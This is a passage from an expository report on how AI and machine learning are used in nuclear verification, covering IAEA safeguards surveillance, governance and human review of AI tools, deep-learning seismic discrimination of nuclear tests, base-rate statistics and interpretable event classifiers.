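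Suppose the older software flags 10,000 events, 50 of which matter. After a 98 per cent cut, the inspector reviews 200. If all 50 are among them, one event in four matters, compared with one in 200 before. The inspector may save less than 98 per cent of the review time, since the remaining events probably need more careful study, but the saving would still be very large.

The claim that the tool misses nothing is harder to establish. If a tool finds all 100 relevant events in a trial, its true miss rate could still be 3 per cent, because a tool with that miss rate would find all 100 about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The events in such a trial would also almost certainly be ordinary fuel movements, so the result would be weak evidence of how the tool performs when an operator is trying to deceive the camera.

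Software compares satellite images of the same site from different dates and marks possible changes, such as a new building. An analyst then has to work out what the building is for. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* reports that AI already helps the IAEA analyse satellite images, but warns that someone could use AI to manipulate them. In 2025, experts advising the IAEA were still recommending that it develop its own benchmarks for this work. Without such benchmarks, high accuracy on ordinary satellite images is weak evidence of accuracy at nuclear sites.

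Document triage is an easier place to start. Analysts often rely on keyword searches, which bring up irrelevant documents and miss relevant ones that use other words. A search for "centrifuge" will also find articles about blood samples. A trained program can rank documents by subject, and other programs can translate foreign texts, transcribe recordings or turn scanned pages into searchable text. An analyst loses only a few minutes reading a document flagged by mistake. Missing a relevant document is more serious, but keyword searches miss some too.

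Large language models, which generate text, are riskier because they can invent plausible answers. Retrieval-augmented generation can reduce this risk. A program first searches a collection of documents, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. The analyst can check the answer against the cited documents, but this will not show whether the program missed an important one.

The agency has also agreed to work with Atomic Canyon, a California company that builds AI models for the nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*, the agreement is meant to make the IAEA's unclassified information, such as its publications, easier to use. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the agency has let a company train models on confidential safeguards data.

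Measurement tools were at an earlier stage when two IAEA staff members, L. Meirose and D. Finker, reviewed them in the safeguards chapter of *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science, and Technology* (Brown, 2022). Researchers had trained models to tell complete spent fuel assemblies from ones with some fuel pins replaced, and to estimate the percentage replaced. In another project, researchers trained a neural network on simulated gamma-ray spectra to estimate the mass of fissile material in mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. This would be useful for impure samples, which are difficult to measure by counting neutrons.

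Meirose and Finker found that the technology was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments but not mature enough to make decisions without a person. The early results came partly from simulations. Researchers know the exact composition of a simulated sample, which helps with training, but the model may learn to rely on features that real samples lack. The robot Alvira describes, which moves across the surface of a fuel pond to check the spent fuel below, was not yet fully autonomous either.

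### The January 2025 workshop

At a workshop in January 2020, the IAEA considered how it might use advances in AI for surveillance (*Emerging Technologies Workshop*, 2020). It held a workshop devoted entirely to AI in Vienna from 27 to 29 January 2025, where its staff met 30 outside experts from universities, research institutions, government agencies and companies.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) mainly recommends starting small, by trying simple tools on well-defined problems rather than waiting for perfect solutions. It favours smaller, traditional models for tasks such as finding and classifying documents, because they are more transparent and sometimes perform better. It says people should check a tool's output for as long as the agency uses it. The report describes AI as already useful for selecting open-source information and reviewing surveillance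 footage.

But according to the same workshop report, AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Ruling out recommendations goes further than keeping a human in the loop, which would still allow a program to draft a conclusion about a state for an official to approve or reject.

The word "cannot" leaves it unclear whether AI is unable to do this task or whether the agency should not allow it to. The report observes more generally that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data". Many AI researchers would dispute this, and a limit based on it would weaken as the models improved. Accountability is a better reason for the limit. If the agency reports that a state may have diverted nuclear material, its officials have to defend that conclusion to governments, and they could not do so just by citing a program's past accuracy.

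The limit is also not binding. The report summarises a workshop, and under its disclaimer the participants are responsible for the views in it. In July 2026, RIA Novosti reported a similar view from the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the final decision should remain with a human as AI develops. He was speaking about AI in general and did not set out how safeguards staff should use it.

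It may be hard to separate a recommendation from a useful warning. In 2026 the agency was seeking support for information systems that help analysts notice significant changes in a state's nuclear fuel cycle. Such changes might lead the agency to revise its inspection plans. A system like this influences where analysts look, even though it recommends no conclusion. If analysts come to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, the software will affect conclusions they formally reach on their own. Experiments with safeguards images have tested how tool errors affect people's judgement.

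### Scarce labels, isolated computers and money

Some obstacles, such as the shortage of labelled examples, would remain even if everyone trusted AI completely. The agency has plenty of footage, but someone usually has to mark what each image shows before a model can be trained on it. The relevant objects and activities vary so much between facilities that a model trained at one plant may not work at another. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* concludes that labelling a large training set for every model is not feasible. Per-camera tools with active learning reduce the labelling, but every camera still requires some.

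Because real diversions are rare, developers have to train models on normal activity, on declared movements of similar objects or on artificial images. Sandia's Limbo dataset combines real and computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, highlights the researchers' warning that a model can learn irrelevant features during training. For example, a model might learn to recognise the floor where containers usually stand, and then miss a container somewhere else.

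The agency's computer systems are another obstacle. It keeps some of its information on a secure "airgapped" network, which has no connection to outside networks. Analysts there cannot send documents to a commercial AI service on the internet. The agency has to host any model it uses on that network, provide enough computing power to run it, and check and install each update. This takes longer than subscribing to a service, and inspectors may receive improvements much later than other users.

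The data are also spread across different systems. A program cannot compare a camera image with an operator's declaration unless it can read both. The agency is planning a shared platform called SGLake to bring its data together under common rules. Staff will have to do much of this work before the more ambitious AI tools can help them, however accurate they are.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives the IAEA a total regular budget of €442.1 million, which covers safeguards as well as nuclear safety and many peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, an article by Madden, a member of the agency's staff, Aparo describes the environment for safeguards as more "financially strained" than ever before.

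The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on extra money, equipment and experts from member states. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) lists 17 capabilities with the highest priority for outside support. They include AI tools for verification, better data systems and training to help staff understand AI. These compete for support with other priorities, such as monitoring new types of reactor and replacing laboratory instruments like mass spectrometers, so slow progress on AI may mean that the agency had more urgent needs.

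Outside support can also create a trust problem. American laboratories and the European Commission developed the main surveillance tools described above. If one of these tools helped expose a violation by a rival of the United States, the rival might well object to the tool because of who built it. Letting states examine the tool would help answer this objection, but it would also show a cheating state what the tool is designed to detect.

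### Confidentiality, errors and a state's right to object

States give the agency access to nuclear plants on the understanding that it will protect what it learns. Camera footage may reveal a plant's layout, security arrangements or commercial secrets, so the agency cannot freely publish it or give it to a software company. Meirose and Finker thought that the agency could share some of its large datasets to help train models, but that this might require changes to its legal framework and those of its member states.

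Removing the footage after training may not solve the problem, because a trained model can retain information about the images it learned from. Alvira asks how the agency can protect a model's outputs as well as its training data, and how it should retire an old AI system without compromising states' privacy. These questions are about whether states trust the people and computers that hold their data, and better accuracy would not reassure a government that worries about leaks.

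Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to check accuracy. NET-VISA's developers could compare its events with those recorded by independent seismic networks, but there is no public collection of secret nuclear activities for testing a surveillance program in a similar way. The agency can test the program internally, but a sceptical state would largely have to trust the agency's account of the result. Joint tests at a willing plant, in which staff move dummy containers and the program tries to detect them, could provide better evidence.

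Before any such test, somebody has to decide what counts as good performance. Kim describes the conflict between two measures:

- Recall is the share of real events that a program finds, like the CTBTO's overlap.
- Precision is the share of the program's alarms that are correct, the opposite of the CTBTO's inconsistency.

Suppose a program reviews 100,000 events, ten of which show an undeclared movement. At a sensitive setting, it finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so the inspector receives about 1,000 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it might produce 100 false alarms but find eight of the ten movements. The stricter setting lowers recall from 100 to 80 per cent and raises precision from about 1 to about 7 per cent.

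The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An inspector can dismiss most false alarms by looking at the image, so the sensitive setting seems better at that stage. But even at the stricter setting, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and an alarm alone would be very poor grounds for accusing a state. Meirose and Finker warned that false alarms can damage both users' trust in the program and the trust between inspectors and member states, while a missed event could seriously harm safeguards. They concluded that the agency needed more accurate output before it used AI in its safeguards processes. Quality assurance slows adoption for a good reason, because it produces the evidence people need to decide how far to trust the AI.

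Performance may also vary from state to state. A model will probably do better at plants that resemble those in its training data, and the agency may have much less footage from a country with one unusual reactor. That country could face more false alarms or weaker monitoring than others. Alvira asks how the agency can demonstrate that its algorithms do not discriminate, and Kim doubts that non-nuclear states will accept a system with uncertain performance in their own facilities. To address these concerns, the agency would need to compare error rates across facilities and states, because overall accuracy could hide the differences. Small countries might provide too little data for a meaningful comparison.

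Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments", as the agency's workshop report points out. This gives the agency a reason to try new methods, but does not settle who is responsible when a program makes a mistake, or whether a conclusion loses credibility because AI contributed to it. The inspector who accepted the output, the manager who approved the tool and the laboratory that trained it might each blame the others. The agency could reduce this problem by naming the official responsible for each decision before it starts using a tool.

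A state that disagrees with a finding can challenge it, and the agency then has to explain its evidence. How much AI complicates this depends on the tool. If a surveillance program flags an image of a cask, the inspector can show the state the image, and nobody has to rely on the program's output. A neural network's estimate that some plutonium is missing is harder to defend, because the estimate itself is the evidence. A second measurement with a traditional instrument would then be more persuasive than an explanation of the network.

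This suggests that the agency can safely give AI more freedom when the output leads a person to evidence they can check independently. It should demand much more of a tool whose output nobody can reproduce another way. Checking the output does not catch missed events, though, because an inspector cannot check an image the program never shows them. The agency would also have to review random samples of what the program discarded.

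### What the agency has decided since

The safeguards department's managers updated its strategy in the autumn of 2025 and adopted an initiative called Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification, or SGAi. The initiative aims to find uses for AI and deploy it, mainly to make safeguards more efficient. According to the IAEA's priorities of January 2026, it will also ensure responsible use through "policies, procedures and governance". That document does not set out the rules for using AI, such as the accuracy threshold a tool must meet or which decisions a person must make.

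The 2025 workshop report calls the future policies internal. Internal policies can still be strict, but states would struggle to judge them without seeing at least the main requirements. The agency could publish its testing standards and its rules on human review without revealing what any camera had recorded.

Authors outside the IAEA have considered how its use of AI should be governed. *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, written at two American nuclear laboratories, proposes an ethical framework using a hypothetical system that looks for signs of misuse and diversion. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Nuclear Peace* considers a possible future AI policy for safeguards. It argues that the policy questions are harder for the IAEA than for most organisations because governments all over the world have a stake in its conclusions. A mistaken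 safeguards finding could worsen a crisis between states.

The agency will have another chance to discuss these questions at its four-yearly Symposium on International Safeguards, in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. Innovation is one of the themes, and the programme refers to the 2025 workshop.

States have also discussed AI in meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. At a preparatory meeting in April and May 2025, many states raised concerns about AI, but Alvira found that they mostly discussed the control of nuclear weapons. China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it has no internationally agreed definition. The meeting ended without agreed recommendations. Safeguards would need a definition too, since human control could mean that an inspector looks at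 every image or only that an official signs the final report.

Alvira proposed that the 2026 Review Conference, scheduled for 27 April to 22 May in New York, start with technical uses of AI such as safeguards, where states might cooperate more easily. She also suggested an independent group of experts to study AI's risks and benefits and share its research with all countries. This seems a sensible way to begin discussion, and it would give smaller states access to expertise they may lack. But it would not by itself produce rules for inspectors, because the IAEA answers to its own member states and governing bodies.

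Alvira concedes that safeguards are political as well. Many states without nuclear weapons are reluctant to support stronger checks on themselves while the nuclear-armed states make little progress on disarmament. Kim expects the same reluctance towards AI surveillance. A government with this objection might accept that the software works perfectly and still oppose it, because more effective inspections would add to obligations it already considers unfair.

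## 2018 to 2026: deep learning and the shortage of nuclear explosions to test it on

Seismologists have few suitable recordings with which to train software to recognise nuclear tests, just as developers of safeguards software have almost no footage of real diversions. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, but many took place in the air or before digital recording, and only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998.

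The shortage matters more for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, than it did for earlier methods. The small networks of the 1990s worked from measurements that seismologists had chosen, such as the strength of a particular wave. A deep network can learn which features matter from the recording itself, but it usually needs many labelled examples. Deep learning has therefore made the most progress on tasks for which earthquakes can supply the examples.

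### Finding the arrival of a wave

The detection software at the International Data Centre (IDC) looks for jumps in the signal, so it can miss a wave that barely rises above the noise. PhaseNet, a deep network that the seismologists Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza introduced in 2018, instead estimates the probability at each moment in a recording that a P-wave is arriving, that an S-wave is arriving, or that the signal is just noise. They trained it on recordings in which people had marked the arrivals, and every earthquake provides more of these.

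*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) reports that seismologists now use PhaseNet widely in research and earthquake monitoring because it outperforms traditional methods. Researchers can run machine pickers on millions of gigabytes of recordings, as the title of *A Global-scale Database of Seismic Phases from Cloud-based Picking at Petabyte Scale* (2025) indicates.

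A better picker could find waves that would otherwise never reach NET-VISA, the IDC's program for grouping detections. But it could also add false detections, so the IDC would have to measure the effect on the finished bulletin, not just count the additional arrivals.

Deep-learning models can also perform worse outside the region they were trained on. In 2026 Sidik described one such model, built to detect weak signals, in the magazine *Eos*. It still detected P-waves well in new areas, but had more trouble with S-waves. This matters less for detecting distant explosions, which depends mostly on P-waves, than for telling explosions from earthquakes, which involves comparing the two kinds of wave.

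At the CTBTO's science conference in September 2025, deep learning was still largely a prospect. Evgeny Burnaev, a Russian computer scientist, gave a keynote on how it might transform the organisation's work. The infrasound and radioactivity examples in his slides, *ML, DL and HPC* (Burnaev, 2025), are typical approaches from the research literature, not results from the IDC's operations.

### Thousands of recordings, few explosions

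Civil earthquake agencies also need to tell explosions from earthquakes, since quarry blasts clutter their catalogues. They can collect plenty of examples, which nobody can do for nuclear explosions. *New CNN based tool* describes a network that researchers trained on events in mainland France from only 2020 and 2021, and then tested on independent French data.

Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, used old recordings instead. Their network classifies P-waves as earthquake, underground nuclear explosion or noise. The preprint, *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, reports that it found over 95 per cent of the signals in the validation set, the examples kept back to check it. But noisy recordings had harmed its performance, so the researchers removed those below a certain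 quality. A small, hidden test would probably produce noisy recordings like the ones they removed.

There are also far more recordings than explosions, because dozens of stations may record the same test. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a training set of 149,326 earthquake observations and 3,523 nuclear ones, which must come from far fewer explosions. Accuracy is a misleading measure with such an imbalance, because a program that labelled every observation an earthquake would be right 97.7 per cent of the time but would never find an explosion.

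Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, avoided both problems to some extent. They trained their model on 25,170 earthquake recordings and 25,170 nuclear recordings, although they reached the nuclear total partly by shifting the start time of each recording to make extra copies. They also noticed that many tests had taken place at the same sites under similar conditions. A network could do well by recognising the site, so they used different source locations in the training and test data.

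Accuracy was about 90 per cent, lower than the 2023 figure of over 95 per cent. The two studies used different data and distances, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the stricter test. Adding features that seismologists consider important, such as the direction of the first motion, brought only small improvements.

Most of the treaty network's stations are far from any given explosion, and some researchers have concentrated on distant recordings. Arora and Le Bras, in *Teleseismic Discrimination Using Deep Learning*, found that a neural network could separate earthquakes from explosions at long range. It did better with the recording itself than with a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies change over time. Their best model could also reliably identify rockbursts, sudden failures of rock in mines. (This Arora is Rayna Arora of the CTBTO's youth group, not Nimar Arora,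 who designed NET-VISA.)

*Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, a poster by developers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reports good results on events of interest but concludes that the accuracy was too low for millions of waveforms a day. At that volume, an error rate of 1 per cent means at least 10,000 errors a day. The poster calls false alarms "mere annoyances" and missed explosions "unacceptable", but 10,000 false alarms a day would be enough to make analysts stop checking them.

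### From 82 to 99 per cent without deep learning

The best-known recent result came from improving a statistical method based on physics, not from a neural network. A March 2024 press release, reproduced in SciTechDaily's *The End of Nuclear Secrecy?* (2024), announced that scientists could now identify underground nuclear tests with 99 per cent accuracy, up from 82 per cent. The underlying paper is *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, by Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024).

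A moment tensor is a set of six numbers that describes the pattern of forces at the source of a seismic event. Removing the event's size from these numbers makes each event a point on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Explosions cluster in one region and earthquakes in others.

Older methods treated each cluster as round, but Hoggard and his colleagues found that the clusters are stretched, so they fitted elongated shapes to them. Their classifier uses Bayes' rule to compare how well a new event fits each cluster. A sceptic can write down the shape of each cluster and check the calculation, which is much harder with a deep network.

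The researchers tested the method on 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes in the western United States. A method with 82 per cent accuracy would have misclassified about 25 of the explosions, but the new one misclassified only two. These were Crowdie, a nuclear test in 1983, and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in 2018, so the 140 were not all nuclear tests. The new method also correctly identified all six North Korean tests.

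This is a large improvement, but the press release overstates it with a headline calling weapon tests "detectable" with 99 per cent accuracy. The method classifies events that somebody has already detected and recorded well enough to calculate a moment tensor. Its success with six North Korean tests is reassuring because they happened far from Nevada, but six is a small sample. A method that missed 39 per cent of such explosions would still identify all six about one time in 20.

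The 98 per cent success rate for earthquakes received less attention. It means that the method mistook about 23 of the 1,149 earthquakes for explosions. Most alarms in this dataset were still correct, because the method also correctly identified 138 explosions. But earthquakes outnumber nuclear tests by far more in practice than the eight to one in this dataset, so at the same error rate a larger share of alarms would be false.

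### One real test among 42,782 events

The IDC's analysts saved 42,782 events in 2013, according to Kushida, Feitio and colleagues, in *Introduction of the Results of a New Automatic Association System*. Only one was a known nuclear test, North Korea's in February. Imagine that a classifier had examined all of them, found the test, and been wrong about just 1 per cent of the others:

False alarms: 0.01 × 42,781 ≈ 428

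Share of alarms that were right: 1 ÷ (1 + 428) ≈ 0.2 per cent

Although the classifier is 99 per cent accurate, more than 99 per cent of its alarms are wrong. This is known as the base-rate problem. When a test looks for something very rare, even a low error rate produces many more false alarms than real finds. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99.998 per cent of the time that year.

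For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the classifier could make only one false alarm in the year. Even showing that a classifier was that good would be hard. Developers would need to run it on about 128,000 ordinary events, or about three years of bulletins, without a false alarm before they could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was that low.

The alarms could still be useful. The classifier in the example would have reduced 42,782 events to 429, or slightly more than one a day, and an analyst could easily study that many in depth.

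Other evidence can change the odds quickly. A finding that is 100 times as likely for an explosion as for an ordinary event multiplies the odds of an explosion by 100. The classifier's alarm is one such finding, and the table adds two more of the same strength.

| Evidence so far | Probability that the event is a nuclear test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.002% |
| The classifier's alarm | 0.2% |
| A second, independent finding | 19% |
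| A third, independent finding | 96% |

The second finding might be the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, and the third might be radioactive xenon that winds could have carried from the site. The multiplication works only if the findings are independent. Two neural networks trained on the same P-wave recordings would probably make many of the same mistakes, so an alarm from the second would add much less evidence than the table suggests.

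The strength of each finding is also uncertain when few explosions are available. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) compared P/S ratios at three stations for five North Korean tests and six aftershocks. It scored each event by its distance from the average explosion, allowing for the spread among explosions, and treated a score above 16.2 as proof that an event did not belong with them. The explosions scored between 0.46 and 3.2, and the aftershocks scored far above the threshold.

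The separation from the aftershocks is impressive, but the explosions' low scores mean very little. The average and spread were calculated from the same five explosions, which makes it mathematically impossible for any of them to score above 3.2. If the ratios follow a bell curve, a sixth explosion of the same kind would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring above 16.2, and the rule would wrongly exclude it. The P/S ratio is still good evidence, because it rests on well-understood physics and on tests elsewhere, but five explosions are too few to set a precise limit.

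### New places, chemical explosions and concealment

Training a network mainly on Nevada explosions could repeat the error that led Americans to overestimate Soviet yields, and the error would be harder to notice. Separating training and test data by location helps check for this. Holding back a whole country's test site from training, as Barama and her colleagues did with North Korea's, is a stricter check.

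Adding data from other regions can also help. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), researchers studying the Pacific Northwest of the United States gradually added outside examples to their training data. The resulting model did well on explosions and surface events, such as landslides, from beyond the region. This is easy to do with quarry blasts and landslides, but a country that has never carried out a nuclear test has no local nuclear explosions to add.

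Chemical explosions can provide some of the missing test data. In October 2023 American researchers set off the equivalent of 16.3 tons of TNT underground in Nevada and produced a magnitude 1.7 event, according to *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025). Another experiment, at Rock Valley in Nevada, compares chemical explosions with unusually shallow earthquakes. These earthquakes occur about two kilometres down and produce signals like those of underground explosions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Desert shake up*. If an explosion and an earthquake happen in nearly the same place, differences between their recordings are more likely to come from the source than from the rock the waves travel through.

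Researchers know the exact size, depth and time of the explosions in these experiments, which they rarely do for other explosions. But 16.3 tons is about a thirtieth of the 500-tonne yield that the treaty network can detect worldwide, so most of its stations are unlikely to record anything. Researchers also have to show that what they learn from chemical blasts applies to nuclear ones. One of the two explosions that Hoggard and his colleagues misclassified was chemical, which is weak evidence that chemical and nuclear explosions may not always look alike.

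A state could also try to make its explosion look unlike the training examples. Almost all the nuclear recordings in the training sets come from test programmes that made little effort to hide the signals. Setting off the bomb in a large cavity would weaken the signal, and earthquakes can hide a small explosion by chance. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz studied a detector that compares new signals with a stored example. It found a small buried explosion almost every time in ordinary noise, but usually missed the same explosion when earthquake signals overlapped with it. This detector was not a neural network, and a deep network might perform better, but researchers would need suitable recordings to find out. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that few explosion datasets also contain natural seismic signals.

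Adding explosion signals to real earthquake recordings, as this study did, is probably the most practical way to test for concealment. Researchers can vary the size of the explosion and the amount of interference and measure when detection fails. American laboratories also tried to measure how much new algorithms improve a whole monitoring system, in an exercise from October 2022 to February 2024. *A Virtual Experiment to Quantify Gains in Explosion Monitoring Techniques* (Carmichael, Berg and Sarathi, 2025) describes how the participants also tested whether very different programs could run together in one system. This matters because a new picker that performs very well by itself may add little if the next program discards its extra detections.

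### Reading gamma rays from 66 million simulated tests

Some nuclear tests are so small that no seismic network would detect them. In a very low-yield test, engineers compress plutonium with conventional explosives inside a steel vessel underground. The nuclear powers generally accept such experiments if they are subcritical, meaning that the chain reaction dies out. The United States has accused Russia and China of exceeding this limit. Inspectors with access to the vessel could identify isotopes in the debris by measuring gamma rays, since each radioactive isotope emits them at particular energies.

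de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, tested whether a program could work out the yield from such measurements. They compared the gamma rays from fission products with those from the remaining plutonium. In simplified form, each ratio is:

ratio = constant × shielding × decay × (earlier fission products + c × yield ÷ plutonium mass)

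The ratio rises with the yield, but it also depends on how thick the steel is, when the test took place and how much plutonium it used. Inspectors may not know these things, so one ratio is not enough. A set of ratios contains more information, because isotopes decay at different speeds and steel weakens gamma rays of some energies more than others.

There are no public measurements from real tests of this kind, so the researchers simulated 66 million spectra, varying the yield, the delay, the steel, the plutonium and the random noise. They extracted 82 ratios from each and compared how well six machine-learning methods could tell whether the yield exceeded a limit. XGBoost did best. It combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the ratios. Its score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 for a limit of one gram of TNT, compared with 0.903 for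 a neural network. For a limit of one kilogram, the scores were 0.997 and 0.993.

This does not show that deep learning is unsuitable for gamma spectra, because the neural network had only two hidden layers of 100 units each and received the same 82 ratios as the other methods. A deep network's main advantage is that it can learn from raw data, which the researchers left for future work.

Most of the winning program's errors were on tests with yields close to the limit. For a limit of 10 kilograms, it wrongly cleared 2 per cent of tests with a true yield of 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of tests at 9 kilograms. If the program alone decided, a state that stayed 10 per cent below the limit would therefore face about a one in eight chance of a false accusation for each test. When the program estimated the yield instead of judging whether it was over the limit, its average error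 was 12.4 per cent.

These are good results for measurements taken a month to a year after the test, but they come from the same simulation as the training data. The researchers kept noisy copies of the same spectrum together, so that the program could not train on one copy and be tested on another. But the simulation used only six thicknesses of steel and ten masses of plutonium, so each test spectrum still closely resembled some in the training data. A real vessel might contain a different alloy, extra equipment or unevenly spread debris. The researchers tried other distributions of debris and found little difference, but the program did badly on cases outside the ranges it had trained on.

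The accuracy figures also leave out spectra in which the plutonium signal was too weak to measure. Even a perfect estimate of the yield would not always show whether a test was subcritical. A reaction that starts with many neutrons and dies out can release as much energy as one that starts with few and briefly grows, and the gamma rays would look the same. The yield rules out a subcritical test only if it exceeds the equivalent of a few tens of grams of TNT. De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues therefore suggest that a limit on yield would be easier to verify than the present standard.

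More real data is available from the CTBTO's radionuclide stations, which have produced gamma spectra for years. Metz, Archambault and Pierson (2025) report in *Confidence building methods for implementation of machine learning tools* that models are learning from hundreds of thousands of spectra that experts at the CTBTO and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had already analysed. The aim is to reduce human error and let experts spend their time reviewing results.

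The three scientists want the tools tested thoroughly under difficult conditions before anyone uses them in operations. Sensible tests would include a faulty detector, a rare isotope and a mixture of isotopes that does not appear in the training data. So far the scientists have published initial ideas for testing but no error rates. Their plan gives analysts reason to expect better evidence later, but no grounds yet for relying on the tools.

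### Rating how much anyone knows about a system

A single accuracy figure leaves out much of what an analyst needs to know before relying on a program. Steinmetz and his colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, designed the Trust Calibration Maturity Model to summarize the rest. An expert rates a system from 1 to 4 in five areas, always for a particular user and task. Level 1 means nobody has properly addressed the area, and level 4 means the evidence is comprehensive. A system has to meet every requirement for a level to reach it.

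The team rated a version of PhaseNet for finding wave arrivals in stored recordings of Italian earthquakes.

| Area | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 3 | Researchers measured it on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | 1 | Researchers measured some bias, but not how performance changes under new conditions |
| Transparency | 2 | Experts can open the network and experiment with it |
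| Safety and security | 1 | It has no protection against misuse or tampering |
| Usability | 1 | Users need to know how to program |

The first rating describes how well people know the system's performance, not how good it is. PhaseNet found about 80 per cent of the arrivals, give or take 5 points. A program that found 95 per cent on one occasion, with no estimate of uncertainty, would get a lower rating. The distinction is useful because an analyst can plan around a known weakness.

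The ratings do not carry over to test-ban monitoring. Under the model's definitions, PhaseNet's performance rating for finding explosion signals at treaty stations would probably fall to 2 until somebody measured its performance there. Security would also matter much more, because a state hiding a test would have a reason to interfere with the data or software.

Steinmetz and colleagues say the model has been very useful in conversations between developers and users, and acknowledge that some of the ratings are subjective. They do not report an experiment testing whether analysts who saw the ratings relied on a program more appropriately than analysts who didn't. Until someone runs such an experiment, the model is best used as a checklist of missing evidence.

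### Explaining a program's decisions

Nobody can read a deep network's rule directly, but researchers can calculate which parts of the input most influenced the output. In the Pacific Northwest study, maps of this influence showed that the networks identified earthquakes mainly from energy between 5 and 15 hertz around the S-wave. For explosions, they relied on lower frequencies, the start of the P-wave and a long tail of shaking.

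A seismologist would find the emphasis on S-waves reassuring, since earthquakes produce stronger ones than explosions do. The low frequencies and the long tail are less reassuring, because most explosions in such a catalogue are presumably quarry and construction blasts near the surface, and a deeply buried nuclear test might not share those features. The explanation is useful because it exposes this possible weakness, but it does not prove that the program is right.

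De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues used a similar method, SHAP, to rank the 82 gamma-ray ratios by their influence on each prediction. Isotopes such as niobium-95 and ruthenium-106 were especially important at low yields. With only 45 of the ratios, the program was almost as good at determining whether a test exceeded a limit. An inspector could check the peaks behind those ratios by hand, and the results would be a better basis for an argument with another government than the program's answer alone.

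Another approach is to build the program from quantities that experts already use. Statisticians at Tel Aviv University and scientists at Israel's national data centre did this for SEL1, the IDC's first automatic list of events, in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026). Their program judges whether a listed event is real, not whether it is nuclear. Like the analysts, it takes account of stations that recorded nothing, which Global Association (GA), the older program that produces SEL1, ignores.

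The new method first finds the location, depth, time and magnitude that best fit the data. It then calculates how well the event agrees with what physics and past events would predict, and gives separate scores for:

- the stations that detected the event
- the stations that did not
- the arrival times
- the strength of the signals

A missing signal counts more when the station was more likely to detect the event. Logistic regression, a simple formula, combines the scores with a few other facts such as the magnitude and the number of stations. An analyst can see which score was low and check the stations that lowered it.

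The researchers trained the program on events from 2013 to 2022 and tested it on 61,658 events from the following year. Over the whole period, analysts had confirmed about 42 of every 100 events on the list. The table assumes the same share in the test year and a setting that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real events, or about two of the 42.

| Method | False events rejected, out of 58 |
|---|---|
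| Simple formula with basic facts only | 18 |
| The same, plus arrival times and signal strengths | 20 |
| The same, plus scores for detecting and non-detecting stations | 35 |
| Random forest using each station's detections | 37 |
| Random forest with all the scores added | 42 |

The scores for detections and missing signals account for most of the improvement. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret, did slightly better than the simple formula, and better still when it also received the expert scores. Using a method that analysts can follow therefore meant accepting about seven extra false events in every 58.

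The program would be risky as an automatic filter. Rejecting 5 per cent of real events means losing about 1,300 in the test year, and weak events detected at few stations are the hardest to judge. It would be safer to use the scores to decide what analysts look at first. A low score can also mean that the record of a real event needs correcting. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues describe one such event in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*. Two stations had apparently missed it, but analysts found that both had detected it, and the score rose sharply after the correction.

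The researchers left the event's location out of the final formula because a state that knew where the program scored events lower could exploit this. Leaving it out avoids much of the objection to NET-VISA, which gives lower scores to events in places without earthquakes. The method may also suit problems with little data. In a simulation with only 100 training examples, the simple formula clearly beat a random forest that used the raw data. But Cohen and colleagues had given the formula the true values for how the simulated sensors behaved, which nobody has for real stations. On the real data, their model tended to overestimate the chance that a station would detect an event, which makes some missing signals look more suspicious than they are.

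They also tested the method only on GA's list. NET-VISA already accounts for missing signals, so the improvement may be much smaller once analysts start from NET-VISA's list.

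## 1990 to 2026: proving that a warhead is real without revealing its design

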